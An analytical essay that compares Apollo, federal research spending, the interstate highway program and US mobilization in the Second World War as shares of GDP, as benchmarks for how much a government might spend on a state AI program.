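Congress voted on Apollo's budget in public every year, so the program is better evidence of what a legislature will knowingly pay for than the Manhattan Project is. Apollo took just under 0.5% of US GDP at its peak, and all federal research and development (R&D), including Apollo, took about 2%.

### What Apollo cost

Published totals for Apollo range from $19.4 billion, the figure the Congressional Research Service uses, to the $25.4 billion that NASA reported to Congress in 1973. In *A new accounting for Apollo*, Dreier rebuilt the cost from NASA's budget submissions and internal records and got $25.8 billion for fiscal years 1960 to 1973. Of this, $20.6 billion paid directly for rockets, spacecraft and operations. The other $5.2 billion paid for launch and test sites, staff and a tracking network, which the lower totals mostly leave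 out. Adding the Gemini flights and the robotic probes that prepared for the landings brings the total to $28 billion.

The table gives Dreier's annual costs next to NASA's total outlays, as listed in OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*. GDP for each year is the national research spending in *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* divided by that spending's percentage of GDP in *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025). Both publications are from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the statistical office of the National Science Foundation. Fiscal years then ran from July to June, so each share uses the average GDP of the two calendar years that the fiscal year spanned.

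| Fiscal year | Apollo ($bn) | Share of GDP | All of NASA ($bn) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 0.88 | 0.15% | 1.26 | 0.22% |
| 1963 | 2.00 | 0.32% | 2.55 | 0.41% |
| 1964 | 3.17 | 0.48% | 4.17 | 0.63% |
| 1965 | 3.20 | 0.45% | 5.09 | 0.71% |
| 1966 | 3.33 | 0.43% | 5.93 | 0.76% |
| 1967 | 3.38 | 0.40% | 5.43 | 0.65% |
| 1968 | 3.01 | 0.33% | 4.72 | 0.52% |
| 1969 | 2.45 | 0.25% | 4.25 | 0.43% |
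| 1970 | 1.93 | 0.18% | 3.75 | 0.36% |

The Apollo column shows obligations, meaning contracts and other commitments, while the NASA column shows payments, which come later. Apollo's spending peaked in dollars in fiscal 1967, but it peaked as a share of GDP in fiscal 1964 because the economy was growing so fast. The program averaged 0.23% of GDP over fourteen years, about the same as the Manhattan Project over five years.

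### Why the peak is reported as 0.4% or 0.8%

The Congressional Research Service's figure of 0.4% of GDP almost certainly counts Apollo alone. Its report puts the program at $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, which is 0.39% of GDP and 2.2% of federal outlays, matching the share of outlays the report gives. Dreier's fuller cost for 1966 is 0.43% of GDP, which also rounds to 0.4%.

The higher share counts all of NASA's spending, including science probes and aeronautics. NASA's outlays of $5.93 billion in fiscal 1966 were 0.76% of fiscal-year GDP or 0.73% of calendar-year GDP, which is why some sources list 0.7% and others 0.8%.

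Neither share is based on the $4.5 billion that the Congressional Research Service gives for NASA as a whole in 1966. That figure comes from the "NASA Total" column in a NASA chronology of the Apollo spacecraft, which Dreier found covers only the agency's R&D account and omits construction and administration. NASA's budget authority in 1966 was $5.18 billion, according to the U.S. government's *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President*. Outlays were higher because NASA was paying for work it had ordered in earlier years. Budget authority had peaked in 1964, at 0.77% of GDP.

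All federal space programs, including the military's, received $6.8 billion in fiscal 1964, or 1.0% of GDP.

AI forecasts that use Apollo as a benchmark depend on whether they count the program alone or all of NASA. Berg and Ho's NASA-based budget is twice their Manhattan-based one mainly because it counts the whole agency. Apollo alone took almost the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project. In a $30.5 trillion economy, Apollo's peak share would be about $146 billion a year, which is the better match for a single AI project. NASA's would be about $233 billion, which better matches a new agency with several missions.

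Cotra's figure for Apollo, 0.9% of GDP a year over four peak years, looks too high. From fiscal 1964 to 1967, Apollo averaged 0.44% of GDP a year, and NASA as a whole averaged 0.69%. Her four-year total of 3.6% is close to the combined funding for civil and military space programs over those years. Dividing Apollo's entire fourteen-year cost by GDP in 1965 alone also gives 3.6%. Apollo's actual share of GDP supports an annual budget about half as large as the one she inferred from it.

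### Why the peak lasted only four years

Apollo's funding grew very quickly. NASA's original budget request for fiscal 1962 included $29.5 million for Apollo, and the final appropriation was $160 million, according to Apollo Explorer's *Appendix 5*. Between the request and the appropriation, the Soviet Union put the first human in space and President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing. Both figures exclude most of the spending on rockets and buildings. With that spending included, Apollo's cost rose more than tenfold in three years, from $0.3 billion in fiscal 1961 to $3.2 billion in fiscal 1964.

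Spending on facilities peaked first, at $638 million in fiscal 1964, and had fallen to $29 million two years later. Spending on rockets peaked in 1966 and on spacecraft in 1967. The workforce grew as fast as the budget. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that contractors employed 36,500 people on the program in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965.

Apollo's budget stayed between $3.2 billion and $3.4 billion for four years, then fell 11% in fiscal 1968 and another 18% in fiscal 1969. When fiscal 1969 ended, three weeks before the first Moon landing, annual spending was 27% below its peak and NASA had committed 84% of the money it would spend on Apollo.

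Spending fell partly because the expensive work was ending. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, attribute the lower costs of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's move from development and procurement into operations. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* describes the same pattern as typical of large space projects, which need most of their money before anything flies.

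NASA as a whole was also losing political support. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the program's spacecraft, dates the decline to 1966 or earlier. Gemini and the early Saturn rockets had gone so well that many Americans thought the space race was already won. President Johnson's social programs and the war in Vietnam were costing more than planned.

NASA asked for $5.58 billion for fiscal 1967. President Johnson reduced this to $5.01 billion and Congress then cut another $44 million, so more than nine-tenths of the reduction came from the White House. The cuts fell on Apollo Applications, a plan to find further uses for Apollo's rockets and spacecraft, while Apollo itself lost almost nothing.

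Apollo, like the Manhattan Project, got roughly what it needed, so its budget doesn't show the most the country would have paid. NASA's wider plans are more informative because the government refused to fund them fully. The agency asked for 0.67% of GDP and received 0.59%. Few precedents include such a refusal, and this one suggests that peacetime support for space reached its limit at around 0.6% to 0.8% of GDP once the Soviet lead had gone. A government that still believed it was losing might have spent more.

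NASA's outlays fell to 0.36% of GDP by fiscal 1970, less than half their peak share. They fell even though Apollo had employed several times as many people as the Manhattan Project and NASA's administrator, James Webb, had built a network of political allies to protect the Moon landing. The jobs may still have softened the cuts.

The goal of returning to the Moon has not by itself restored Apollo-level funding. Dreier compared the Space Launch System, the rocket for NASA's current lunar program, with the Saturn V at the same stage of development. The Space Launch System had received $17.5 billion by 2019, compared with $60 billion for the Saturn V after adjusting for inflation.

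### From the wartime research office to the peak of 1964

Apollo was part of a much longer expansion of federal research that began in the Second World War. *Crisis Innovation* describes the wartime effort as the federal government's first significant investment in research. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) ran most of it and placed thousands of contracts with companies and universities. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *Inventing the Endless Frontier*, estimate that OSRD spent roughly 10 to 100 times what the government had spent before.

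Federal research spending during World War II, as a share of GDP, depends heavily on whether the Manhattan Project counts as research. Most of the project's money went to building factories, but counting all of it as research adds about 0.4% of GDP in 1944. By comparison, all federal research spending was 0.3% of GDP in fiscal 1949, the first year in the U.S. budget office's series in *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2007, Historical Tables*.

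Federally funded R&D rose from 0.71% of GDP in 1953, when the National Science Foundation's series starts, to 1.31% in 1957, 1.64% in 1960 and a record 1.86% in 1964. Slightly more than half of this rise had happened by the end of 1957, before Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched that October, could have had much effect on budgets. Some of the earlier growth may come from a change in the survey, since research funded by business also jumped in 1956. Even so, the military build-up of the 1950s deserves at least as much credit as the space race, although many accounts attribute the growth to Sputnik.

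The budget office's figures overstate Sputnik's effect on federal research spending. They show spending almost doubling in one year, from 0.7% of GDP in fiscal 1958 to 1.3% in fiscal 1959, with nearly all of the increase in the Defense Department. NCSES, which surveys the organizations that do the research, shows a rise from 1.45% to only 1.57% over the same two years. The Defense Department probably reclassified some of its existing work as research.

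The two series also differ on the height of the peak, though not its date. The budget office puts it at 2.2% of GDP in fiscal 1964. Statisticians have since revised GDP for those years upward, and dividing the same outlays by current GDP figures gives 2.1%. The rest of the gap probably arises because agencies report more research spending than the recipients do. Including laboratory buildings and equipment raises the figure further, and on that basis the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018) records obligations of $15.3 billion for fiscal 1964, or 2.3% of GDP. "Nearly 2%" is a fair summary of the NSF series, and any reasonable definition gives a peak close to that.

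*The Federal Government's R&D Intensity Has Fallen by 50 Percent Since 1964* (Ostertag 2026) gives much lower figures, falling from 0.62% to 0.28% of GDP. These match spending on research done inside federal laboratories, which received only a third of federal research money in 1964. They exclude research that the government pays companies and universities to do, which includes nearly all of Apollo's contracts.

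### Defense, space and everything else

The U.S. government's *Budget for Fiscal Year 1997, Historical Tables* lists research outlays by agency. The table shows these outlays as shares of GDP, with military nuclear research included in defense.

| Fiscal year | Defense | NASA | Other | All federal R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1.12% | 0.06% | 0.20% | 1.38% |
| 1964 | 1.19% | 0.56% | 0.33% | 2.09% |
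| 1966 | 0.91% | 0.69% | 0.32% | 1.92% |
| 1970 | 0.77% | 0.35% | 0.33% | 1.45% |
| 1980 | 0.52% | 0.17% | 0.39% | 1.08% |
| 1987 | 0.77% | 0.07% | 0.27% | 1.11% |
| 1995 | 0.50% | 0.12% | 0.29% | 0.90% |

Military research was already above 1% of GDP when Apollo began. NASA accounted for about 70% of the increase between 1960 and 1964, and the peak came in the short period when military and NASA spending were both large. Research on health, energy, agriculture and all other civilian subjects never exceeded about 0.4% of GDP in these years.

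Federal research spending fell as a share of GDP after 1964 because GDP grew faster than outlays. Outlays rose about 10%, from $13.8 billion in fiscal 1964 to $15.2 billion in fiscal 1970, while GDP grew by 58%.

Later emergencies did little to reverse the trend. In 1977, President Carter called the energy crisis the "moral equivalent of war", yet the Congressional Research Service found that energy research peaked at only 0.1% of GDP. It notes that energy policy, unlike Apollo, had several conflicting goals, and that the resulting technology had to appeal to private buyers, whereas the government was its own customer for the Moon landing. The military build-up of the 1980s had more effect, but it raised total federal research spending only from 1.04% of GDP in 1978 to 1.21% in 1985.

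Federal research spending was 0.63% of GDP in 2024, according to NCSES (2026), about a third of its peak share. The military still receives the largest part. Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Seven Recent Developments in US Science Funding* (2023) puts the Defense Department at around 55% of federal research funding in 2022, the National Institutes of Health at just over 20% and NASA at 6%.

A narrower definition of development accounts for a small part of the fall in federal R&D spending as a share of GDP. Since fiscal 2016, the official figures have counted only "experimental development" among development spending, according to NCSES's *Since the 1950s, Federal R&D Funding Has Shifted from Development to Research*. This appears to exclude the $44 billion in the Aspen group's breakdown for improving military systems already in use. Adding it back would raise the 2022 share from 0.63% to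 about 0.8%, still less than half the 1964 level.

### Would a 2% limit apply to AI?

Total federal research spending stayed near 2% of GDP at the height of the Cold War, when the United States was pursuing both a Moon landing and a missile race. If the government spent 3% of GDP on AI research alone, as a forecast might assume, that one program would take a larger share of GDP than all federal research did in 1964, including missile and medical research.

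There are two plausible reasons why research spending rose no further. One is a shortage of scientists and engineers. They take years to train and their pay makes up most of the cost of research, so a government that raises its research budget faster than their numbers grow may raise salaries more than it increases the amount of research. The other is that politicians were unwilling to fund more.

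The evidence for a shortage is weak. Apollo's contractors increased their workforce tenfold in five years. Business-funded research also grew from 0.77% of GDP in 1958 to 0.86% in 1964, while the federal effort was expanding, so the government had not obviously used up the supply of researchers. By 2024, business was spending 2.54% of GDP on research, and the national total was well above its 1964 level. Over several decades, an economy can support more research than the federal government ever bought. In the fiscal 1967 budget, the White House turned down projects that NASA was ready to start, which suggests that politics was the more likely constraint.

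If a shortage of people limited federal research spending, it would limit spending on AI hardware much less. A government that wants twice as many chips can order them from existing manufacturers if they have the capacity, and it does not need twice as many scientists to design them. By contrast, about 73% of federal research spending in 1964 went to development, which included a good deal of hardware, but mostly prototypes and small numbers of specialized machines. Buildings and equipment for research were only 7% of the total.

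Berg and Ho's AI project would spend 80% of its budget on hardware, leaving at most 20% for research. Federal research spending is now 1.2 percentage points of GDP below its 1964 record, so the project would need a budget of about 6% of GDP for its research portion to push the federal total past that record. The hardware spending would become harder to justify than the research spending long before the budget reached that size.

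If politics limited research spending, some of that limit would also apply to AI, because a legislator who thinks a program costs too much probably won't care whether the money buys chips or salaries. But research spending is still a poor guide to how much hardware a government will buy, since the same Congresses that kept research near 2% of GDP approved defense budgets several times as large, with much of the money for equipment. Procurement and construction are therefore better precedents for the hardware in a state AI program, and federal research is a better precedent for the laboratories that would use it.

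## The interstate highways

Spending on the interstate highways peaked at about 0.5% of US GDP in 1964, almost exactly the same share as Apollo at its peak. Unlike Apollo, the program was not a race against a rival power, and drivers paid for most of it through fuel taxes. It also lasted far longer. The Federal Highway Administration (1997), which oversaw construction, recorded Interstate spending in every year from 1953 to 1995.

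### What the system cost

In 1955, the Bureau of Public Roads, the predecessor of the Federal Highway Administration, estimated that the system would cost $23.2 billion over ten years. General Lucius Clay, whom President Eisenhower had asked for a financing plan, added $4 billion for more city routes. Congress then debated a program of about $27 billion. The agency's *The Golden Fleece* explains that this figure left out 2,319 miles of urban routes the Bureau had yet to designate. The figure was also based on mostly upgrading existing rural roads, but many routes had to be built on new land.

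The official estimate of the system's cost rose from $37.6 billion in 1958 to $56.5 billion in 1968 and $104.3 billion in 1977, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Part III* (1998), a history of the program's costs. The last estimate, in 1991, was $128.9 billion, of which the federal government was to pay $114.3 billion, or 89%. The agency's yearly spending figures add up to $113.5 billion through 1995, so the final estimate was accurate.

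Senator William Proxmire called the increase the worst civilian cost overrun in the federal government. Much of the increase was inflation. The agency assigned causes to $79 billion of the increase since 1958, and higher unit prices accounted for 52% of that. Land accounted for 10%, and overruns on construction contracts for only 3%. In 1981, Congress cut $15 billion from the estimate by narrowing the definition of a finished system.

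The rising estimates lengthened the program but had little effect on its yearly budget. The original plan implied spending about $2.7 billion a year. From 1957 to 1966, federal spending averaged $2.0 billion a year, or about $2.2 billion with the states' contribution. By the end of 1968, the federal government had spent $26 billion, nearly all of the original estimate, but the system was less than half paid for.

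The table compares federal spending on Interstate construction with all federal highway spending, as reported in the Federal Highway Administration's *Federal Funds Expended for Highways, by Type of Expenditures, 1921-1995* (1997). GDP is from the calendar-year series used to calculate the Apollo shares.

| Year | Interstate construction ($bn) | Share of GDP | All federal highway spending ($bn) | Share of GDP |
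|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 0.44 | 0.09% | 1.16 | 0.25% |
| 1960 | 1.60 | 0.30% | 3.18 | 0.59% |
| 1964 | 2.90 | 0.42% | 3.96 | 0.58% |
| 1970 | 3.25 | 0.30% | 5.08 | 0.47% |
| 1975 | 3.16 | 0.19% | 6.23 | 0.37% |
| 1980 | 4.38 | 0.15% | 11.56 | 0.40% |
| 1985 | 3.92 | 0.09% | 14.82 | 0.34% |
| 1990 | 3.90 | 0.07% | 15.59 | 0.26% |
| 1995 | 1.57 | 0.02% | 20.11 | 0.26% |

Federal spending on the interstates peaked in dollars in 1980, but as a share of GDP it peaked in 1964, at 0.42%. If the states paid their usual tenth of the cost, total spending that year was 0.47% of GDP. A separate count in the Federal Highway Administration's *Highway Statistics Summary to 1985*, which covers all levels of government and includes toll roads, also gives 0.47% for 1959.

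Federal spending on the interstates averaged 0.33% of GDP over the fifteen busiest years, 1958 to 1972, or about 0.37% including the 10% of the cost that states paid. In a $30.5 trillion economy, 0.37% would be roughly $110 billion a year, compared with $144 billion at the peak-year share.

### Why published shares run from 0.1% to 2%

The lowest published share, about 0.1% of GDP a year, comes from spreading the cost over several decades. Dividing total federal Interstate spending from 1957 to 1995 by total US GDP over those 39 years gives 0.10%. This method gives most weight to the later years, when construction was winding down and GDP in current dollars was up to sixteen times larger than in 1957. Averaging the 39 yearly shares instead gives 0.19%.

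The highest share comes from Tunguz, who lists the interstate highways at 2.0% of GDP in 1964. That is more than four times the system's actual share, but it matches government spending on all roads. The Federal Highway Administration's *Funding for Highways, All Units of Government, 1921-1995* (1997) puts federal, state and local spending on roads at $13.7 billion in 1964, which is 2.0% of that year's GDP. Consumer prices have risen a little more than tenfold since 1964, so $13.7 billion is about the $142 billion in today's money that Tunguz gives.

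| What the share counts | Amount ($bn) | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Interstate spending, 1957–1995, over GDP for all those years | 113.3 | 0.10% |
| Federal Interstate spending, average of the yearly shares | – | 0.19% |
| Federal Interstate spending in 1964 | 2.9 | 0.42% |
| The same with the states' tenth | 3.2 | 0.47% |
| All federal highway spending in 1964 | 4.0 | 0.58% |
| Construction of all public roads in 1964 | 8.2 | 1.20% |
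| All public spending on roads in 1964 | 13.7 | 2.01% |

Two-fifths of the $13.7 billion went to maintenance ($3.1 billion), administration, highway police, interest and the repayment of old debt. The rest paid for construction on all public roads, including county roads and city streets. The 2.0% of GDP is a fair measure of what Americans spent on public roads, but it is too high a benchmark for a single national program. At today's GDP, it would be about $610 billion a year.

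### A tax that paid for the roads

Congress first set aside money for the interstate system in 1952, but only $25 million a year. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 provided for 41,000 miles of road and committed the federal government to paying 90% of the cost. The states built the roads and paid the rest.

The act also created the Highway Trust Fund. Until then, the federal government had treated taxes on fuel and vehicles, about $3 billion in 1956, as general revenue. The fuel tax and several others now went into the fund, which could be used only for roads. The fund's first-year tax income was $1.48 billion, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Federal Highway Trust Fund*, and 90% of it came from motor fuel. Eisenhower had insisted that the program add nothing to the budget deficit, so the fund worked on a "pay-as-you-go" basis.

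Unlike the Manhattan Project and Apollo, the Interstate program got only what its tax brought in, and this soon limited construction. In 1959 and 1960, the Highway Trust Fund spent $929 million more than it took in and used up almost nine-tenths of its reserve. Congress raised the gasoline tax from 3 to 4 cents a gallon, but Interstate spending still fell 13% in 1960.

Revenue did not always limit construction. From 1967 to 1970, the Highway Trust Fund took in $2.4 billion more than it spent, so Congress or the White House must have been holding construction below the level that drivers' taxes had already paid for.

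### Steady dollars and a falling share

From 1964 to 1978, federal Interstate spending stayed between $2.7 billion and $3.6 billion a year. Apollo, which depended on annual appropriations, lost 43% of its budget in the three years after fiscal 1967. Both programs competed with the Vietnam War and Johnson's social programs for federal money, but the highway trust fund could not be spent on the war or those programs.

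The law also avoided a yearly debate over whether to continue the highway program. The federal government told states their share of the money a year ahead, so they could plan construction. In fiscal 1995, it was still distributing $1.8 billion for the Interstate System under a section of the 1956 act, according to a Federal Highway Administration notice. But Congress delayed the money several times by failing to approve a new cost estimate.

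The tax was probably not the only reason the program was stable. There were always more sections of highway to finish, whereas Apollo was running out of expensive work by 1967. Every state except Alaska also received Interstate construction money, which gave nearly every member of Congress a reason to support the program.

But highway spending did follow the tax. The gasoline tax stayed at 4 cents a gallon from 1960 to 1982, while consumer prices more than tripled. Interstate spending peaked in nominal dollars in 1980, but it bought about 40% less than in 1964 and was almost two-thirds smaller as a share of GDP. Congress raised the gasoline tax to 9 cents in 1983 and raised the diesel tax further the next year. Trust-fund spending grew from $8.0 billion in 1982 to $12.8 billion in 1985.

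The dedicated tax protected the program from sudden cuts, but inflation and economic growth still eroded it. A tax set as a percentage of the fuel price would have held its value better than one set in cents per gallon.

### Could AI users pay for a state program?

A government could pay for AI the way the United States paid for the interstate highways, by treating computing capacity as infrastructure that many industries use and charging the users for it. This would not require a war or a race with another country. The Highway Trust Fund collected $3.5 billion in taxes in 1964, or 0.51% of GDP, so Congress has accepted user charges in peacetime that were large enough to pay for a program on the scale of Apollo.

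Drivers on the new highways paid only part of the cost, however. *A Six Decade Long Run Average Cost Analysis of Dwight D. Eisenhower* (2021), published by the rail-industry magazine *Railway Age*, estimates that federal and state fuel taxes on Interstate driving came to $486 million in 1964, about 17% of that year's spending on the system, and did not cover a full year's spending until 1983. A rail magazine has an interest in showing that road users pay too little, but the basic point is sound, because in the early years the system was still small and everyone who bought gasoline was paying for it.

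An AI program would need a similarly broad funding base. A fee on customers of the government's own computing cluster would raise almost nothing until the cluster was running. A tax on all commercial AI services, or on all data-center computing, could raise money from the start, but it would also fall on companies competing with the state program and on many customers who would never use it. Drivers had less reason to object to paying for the interstates, since most could expect to use one eventually. People paying for a cluster that trained one secret military model would get no such benefit.

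Public money may also displace spending that would have happened anyway. In 1956, toll-road authorities, which mostly borrowed against future tolls, spent $798 million of the $1,282 million that went to Interstate routes. In 1961 they spent only $151 million. Federal Interstate spending rose by $1.7 billion over those five years, but total spending on the routes rose by only $1.2 billion. Some of the turnpikes were probably nearing completion, so the federal program may not have caused the whole decline. A state AI program could displace more spending, because private companies are already buying the same chips.

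### Roads last and chips do not

The most important difference between highways and AI hardware is how long they last. The original 42,794-mile system was 46 years old and still carrying traffic when the Federal Highway Administration assessed it. Chips lose most of their value within a few years, even when they still work. If performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49x a year, computing speed that costs $100 today will cost about $30 in three years and $14 in five.

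If a government spends $100 billion a year on roads that last 40 years and the same amount on chips that last five, after five years it has $500 billion of working roads and $500 billion of working chips, valued at their purchase price. After 20 years, it has $2 trillion of roads but still only $500 billion of chips, because from the sixth year onward the entire chip budget goes to replacing old ones.

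The new chips are faster than the ones they replace, so the program's total computing speed still grows 1.49x a year, entirely from better hardware rather than from accumulating chips. Keeping every chip it had ever bought running would give the program only about 16% more computing speed after 20 years, because the oldest chips would be so slow compared with new ones.

Short lifetimes also make user charges much higher. Before interest and running costs, drivers can repay a 40-year road at 2.5% of its cost each year, while users of a five-year chip have to repay 20%. Buildings and power lines last longer than chips, but they would be a small part of the budget if 80% went to hardware, as Berg and Ho assume.

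A country can keep its roads after cutting the construction budget, as the United States did when federal spending on Interstate construction fell from 0.42% of GDP to 0.02%. The government did not spend more on maintaining the interstates than on building them until 1993, 36 years after construction began in earnest. A chip program would reach the same point in about five years. If it then cut its budget, its computing capacity would start falling behind that of any rival still spending at the old rate.

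Interstate spending stayed above 0.37% of GDP for only four years, from 1963 to 1966, so the construction peak is a poor guide to what a government would spend on chips year after year. Total federal highway spending is a better comparison because it includes repairs and rebuilding as well as new routes. It stayed between 0.3% and 0.6% of GDP from 1959 to 1986, which would be about $90 billion to $180 billion a year in today's economy.

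## World War II mobilization

In 1944, the United States spent about 40% of its GDP on the Second World War. Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan reached higher shares. A war is a very broad purpose, though forecasters sometimes treat these figures as the most that an economy can devote to a single purpose. The B-29 bomber, one of the war's most expensive weapons, accounted for at most about 1% of US GDP in its peak year.

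Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, collected military spending as a share of national income for the main powers.

| Year | United States | Britain | Soviet Union | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 1% | 15% | – | 23% | 22% |
| 1940 | 2% | 44% | 17% | 40% | 22% |
| 1941 | 11% | 53% | 28% | 52% | 27% |
| 1942 | 31% | 52% | 61% | 64% | 33% |
| 1943 | 42% | 55% | 61% | 70% | 43% |
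| 1944 | 42% | 53% | 53% | – | 76% |

German records become unreliable after 1943, but Harrison thinks Germany's share probably reached three quarters in 1944. The Soviet column uses 1937 prices, while the others use each year's prices. At wartime prices, the Soviet share would be far lower because weapons became cheaper and food much more expensive.

The highest shares did not last. Japan and Germany both collapsed soon after their shares reached three quarters of national income. The Soviet Union probably could not have kept up its 1942 effort from its own resources for more than a year, according to *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison 1988). Britain stayed above 50% for four years without major breakdowns in food or power supplies, so about half is a better estimate of what a rich country could sustain.

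A low share sometimes reflected a shortage of supplies rather than an unwillingness to spend. Japan and Italy depended on imported fuel and materials, which the Allied blockade cut off. Japan struggled to raise its share before 1943, and Italy never got above 23%, although both were fighting for survival by the end.

### Why the US peak ranges from 36% to 54%

Published figures for the American peak differ by half, even though they describe almost the same spending. Some are shares of gross national product (GNP), which for the United States is nearly the same as GDP. Others are shares of net national product, which excludes depreciation and, in Harrison's version, sales taxes and similar charges.

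| What the share counts | Year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending above the prewar level, over GDP | Fiscal 1945 | 35.8% |
| All defense outlays, over GDP | Fiscal 1944 | 37.8% |
| Military spending over GNP, both at 1939 prices | 1944 | 39.9% |
| Military spending over GNP, at current prices | 1944 | 41.9% |
| Defense purchases in today's national accounts, over GDP | 1944 | 43.3% |
| Military spending over GNP, both at 1958 prices | 1944 | 45% |
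| Military spending over net national product | 1944 | 54% |

The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Major U.S. Wars* gives the lowest figure, after subtracting the average military budget of the three years before the war. Most sources use either 37.8% or a figure near 42%. The 37.8% comes from the government's budget series, *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, which puts defense at 37% to 38% of GDP in each fiscal year from 1943 to 1945. The higher figure comes from the national accounts, the records statisticians use to calculate GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment* puts defense purchases at $86.8 billion in 1943 and $97.3 billion in 1944, or about 43% of GDP in both years.

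Fiscal years explain little of this gap. Defense purchases averaged $92 billion a year in calendar 1943 and 1944, but the Treasury paid out only $79 billion for defense in fiscal 1944, which covered half of each year. Most of the $13 billion difference must therefore come from what each set of accounts includes. The budget records payments, while the national accounts record what the government acquired, whenever it paid. Today's national accounts also count depreciation on weapons and bases that the government already owned. Harrison used older accounts without this depreciation, which is probably why his 42% falls between the two.

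For a forecaster, 37% to 38% is the better upper limit on what a treasury pays out, and 42% or 43% is the better upper limit on the share of national output.

Comparisons between countries are more prone to error. The historian Berenice Carroll calculated that Britain had devoted 64% of its national income to the war, compared with 42% in the United States. Harrison found that she had divided war spending by net product for Britain but by gross product for the United States. The two measures differed by more than a fifth of American GNP. She had also counted British repayments of prewar defense loans as war spending. When calculated on the same basis, the two countries' peaks are much closer, and which is higher depends on how the calculation treats American aid.

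### Resources from other countries

Through Lend-Lease, the United States supplied its allies with weapons, food and materials without requiring immediate payment. The American government counted these goods as military spending, and the recipients counted them again. Harrison's 1988 paper separates what each country used in its own war effort from what it supplied from its own output. The table gives both as shares of net national product in 1943 (1944 for the United States).

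| Country | Used in its own war effort | Supplied from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 54% |
| Britain | 57% | 47% |
| Soviet Union | 76% | 58% |
| Germany | 76% | 60% |

Foreign supplies let three of these countries use more than they produced. Germany's net imports equaled 16% of its national income in 1943. Britain's reached 17% in 1940 and, over the whole war, totaled more than a year of its prewar national income. By 1944, almost 40% of Britain's armaments came from overseas.

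Germany took its foreign resources by force. Harrison reports that it extracted 30% to 40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, though much less from the poorer countries of eastern Europe. By 1944 it also held 7.5 million prisoners of war and forced laborers, whose work does not appear in the import figures.

The Congressional Research Service says its figures for American war costs exclude aid to allies, but they probably include most of Lend-Lease. Lend-Lease came to about 15% of US military spending, which would be more than 5% of GDP. All federal spending outside defense was only 5.8% of GDP in fiscal 1944, including interest and the cost of civilian government.

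The second column of the table is the safer guide to a spending ceiling because it shows how much of its own output each economy could give up. A state AI program could also draw on foreign output by importing chips, but it would normally have to pay for them, whereas Britain received much of its foreign supplies on credit.

### Where the American resources came from

Most of the output the US devoted to the war came from economic growth. The table splits real US output into military and non-military parts, using Harrison's GDP series and his military shares at constant prices.

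| Year | Total output (1939 = 100) | War | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 1940 | 109 | 2 | 106 |
| 1941 | 126 | 14 | 112 |
| 1942 | 142 | 45 | 97 |
| 1943 | 161 | 69 | 92 |
| 1944 | 173 | 78 | 95 |

On these figures, output grew almost as much between 1939 and 1944 as war spending did. Harrison's 1988 paper, which uses net product, estimates that growth in output covered only about two-thirds of the increase in war spending. On either estimate, Americans gave up far less than 42% of what they had before. Civilian output fell 18% from its 1941 peak to 1943, and in 1944 it was only about 4% below its 1939 level.

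The economy could grow this fast because much of it had been idle. In fiscal 1940, about 17% of the labor force was out of work, and American factories had much more unused capacity than the other powers' factories. By June 1944, 40% of the workforce was in uniform or in war work, so the unemployed could have filled fewer than half of those positions. The rest of the labor came from new workers, longer hours and people leaving civilian jobs. Productivity also rose.

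Other countries had less slack. Economic growth covered just over half of the increase in Britain's domestically financed war spending, and at most a third of the increase in Germany's. The Soviet Union had almost no slack when Germany invaded, and its real income fell by more than two-fifths between 1940 and 1942. Nearly everything it spent on the war had to come from civilian use or its allies. A rich country at full employment today would fall somewhere between Britain and the Soviet Union, since it would have few idle workers but would not necessarily have lost territory.

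American civilian output shrank once the economy had no slack left. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, defense added 29 percentage points to real GDP growth in 1942 and 20 points in 1943, more than the economy grew in either year. Harrison (1988) reports that household consumption kept rising throughout the war. If so, the cuts must have fallen on private investment, such as housing and civilian factories, and on civilian government spending. Federal spending outside defense fell from 8.1% of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 4.4% in fiscal 1945.

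The government paid for the war with taxes and debt. Federal receipts rose from 6.8% of GDP in fiscal 1940 to 20.9% in fiscal 1944. They covered about two-fifths of federal spending from 1942 to 1945, and borrowing covered the rest. The deficit reached 30% of GDP in fiscal 1943, and federal debt held by the public rose from 42% of GDP in 1941 to 106% in 1945.

Taxes and war bonds left households with less to spend, but not enough less to match the shortage of civilian goods. Without controls, people would have bid up the prices of the goods that remained. The government therefore capped prices and wages, rationed some consumer goods and allocated materials to factories. Households saved the wages they could not spend, and much of that saving financed government debt.

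By mid-1942, federal agencies had signed war contracts worth more than the entire GNP of 1941. Harrison reports that a coherent system of control took eighteen months to emerge. Some new defense plants then stood idle for lack of workers or materials. An AI program could face the same problem if chip output were limited.

Even so, the United States never had to direct civilians into industrial jobs, as Britain did. Harrison concludes that it never came close to the point where diverting more workers and materials to the war would have hurt the war effort itself. The economy could therefore have supported a share above 42%, at least for a few years.

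### The dispute over wartime GDP

These shares depend on prices, and during the war the government set many of them. The economic historian Robert Higgs argues that this makes the official figures for wartime output close to meaningless. Nobody bought tanks in a market, so their recorded cost is a poor measure of their value. Price caps also hid inflation in civilian goods, which makes real consumption look higher than it was. Higgs concludes that Americans became poorer after 1941, and that unemployment disappeared mainly because the armed forces drafted so many men.

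Hugh Rockoff's research on price controls supports part of this argument. Sellers evaded the caps by lowering quality, dropping cheaper products and selling on the black market, so official price indexes understated inflation.

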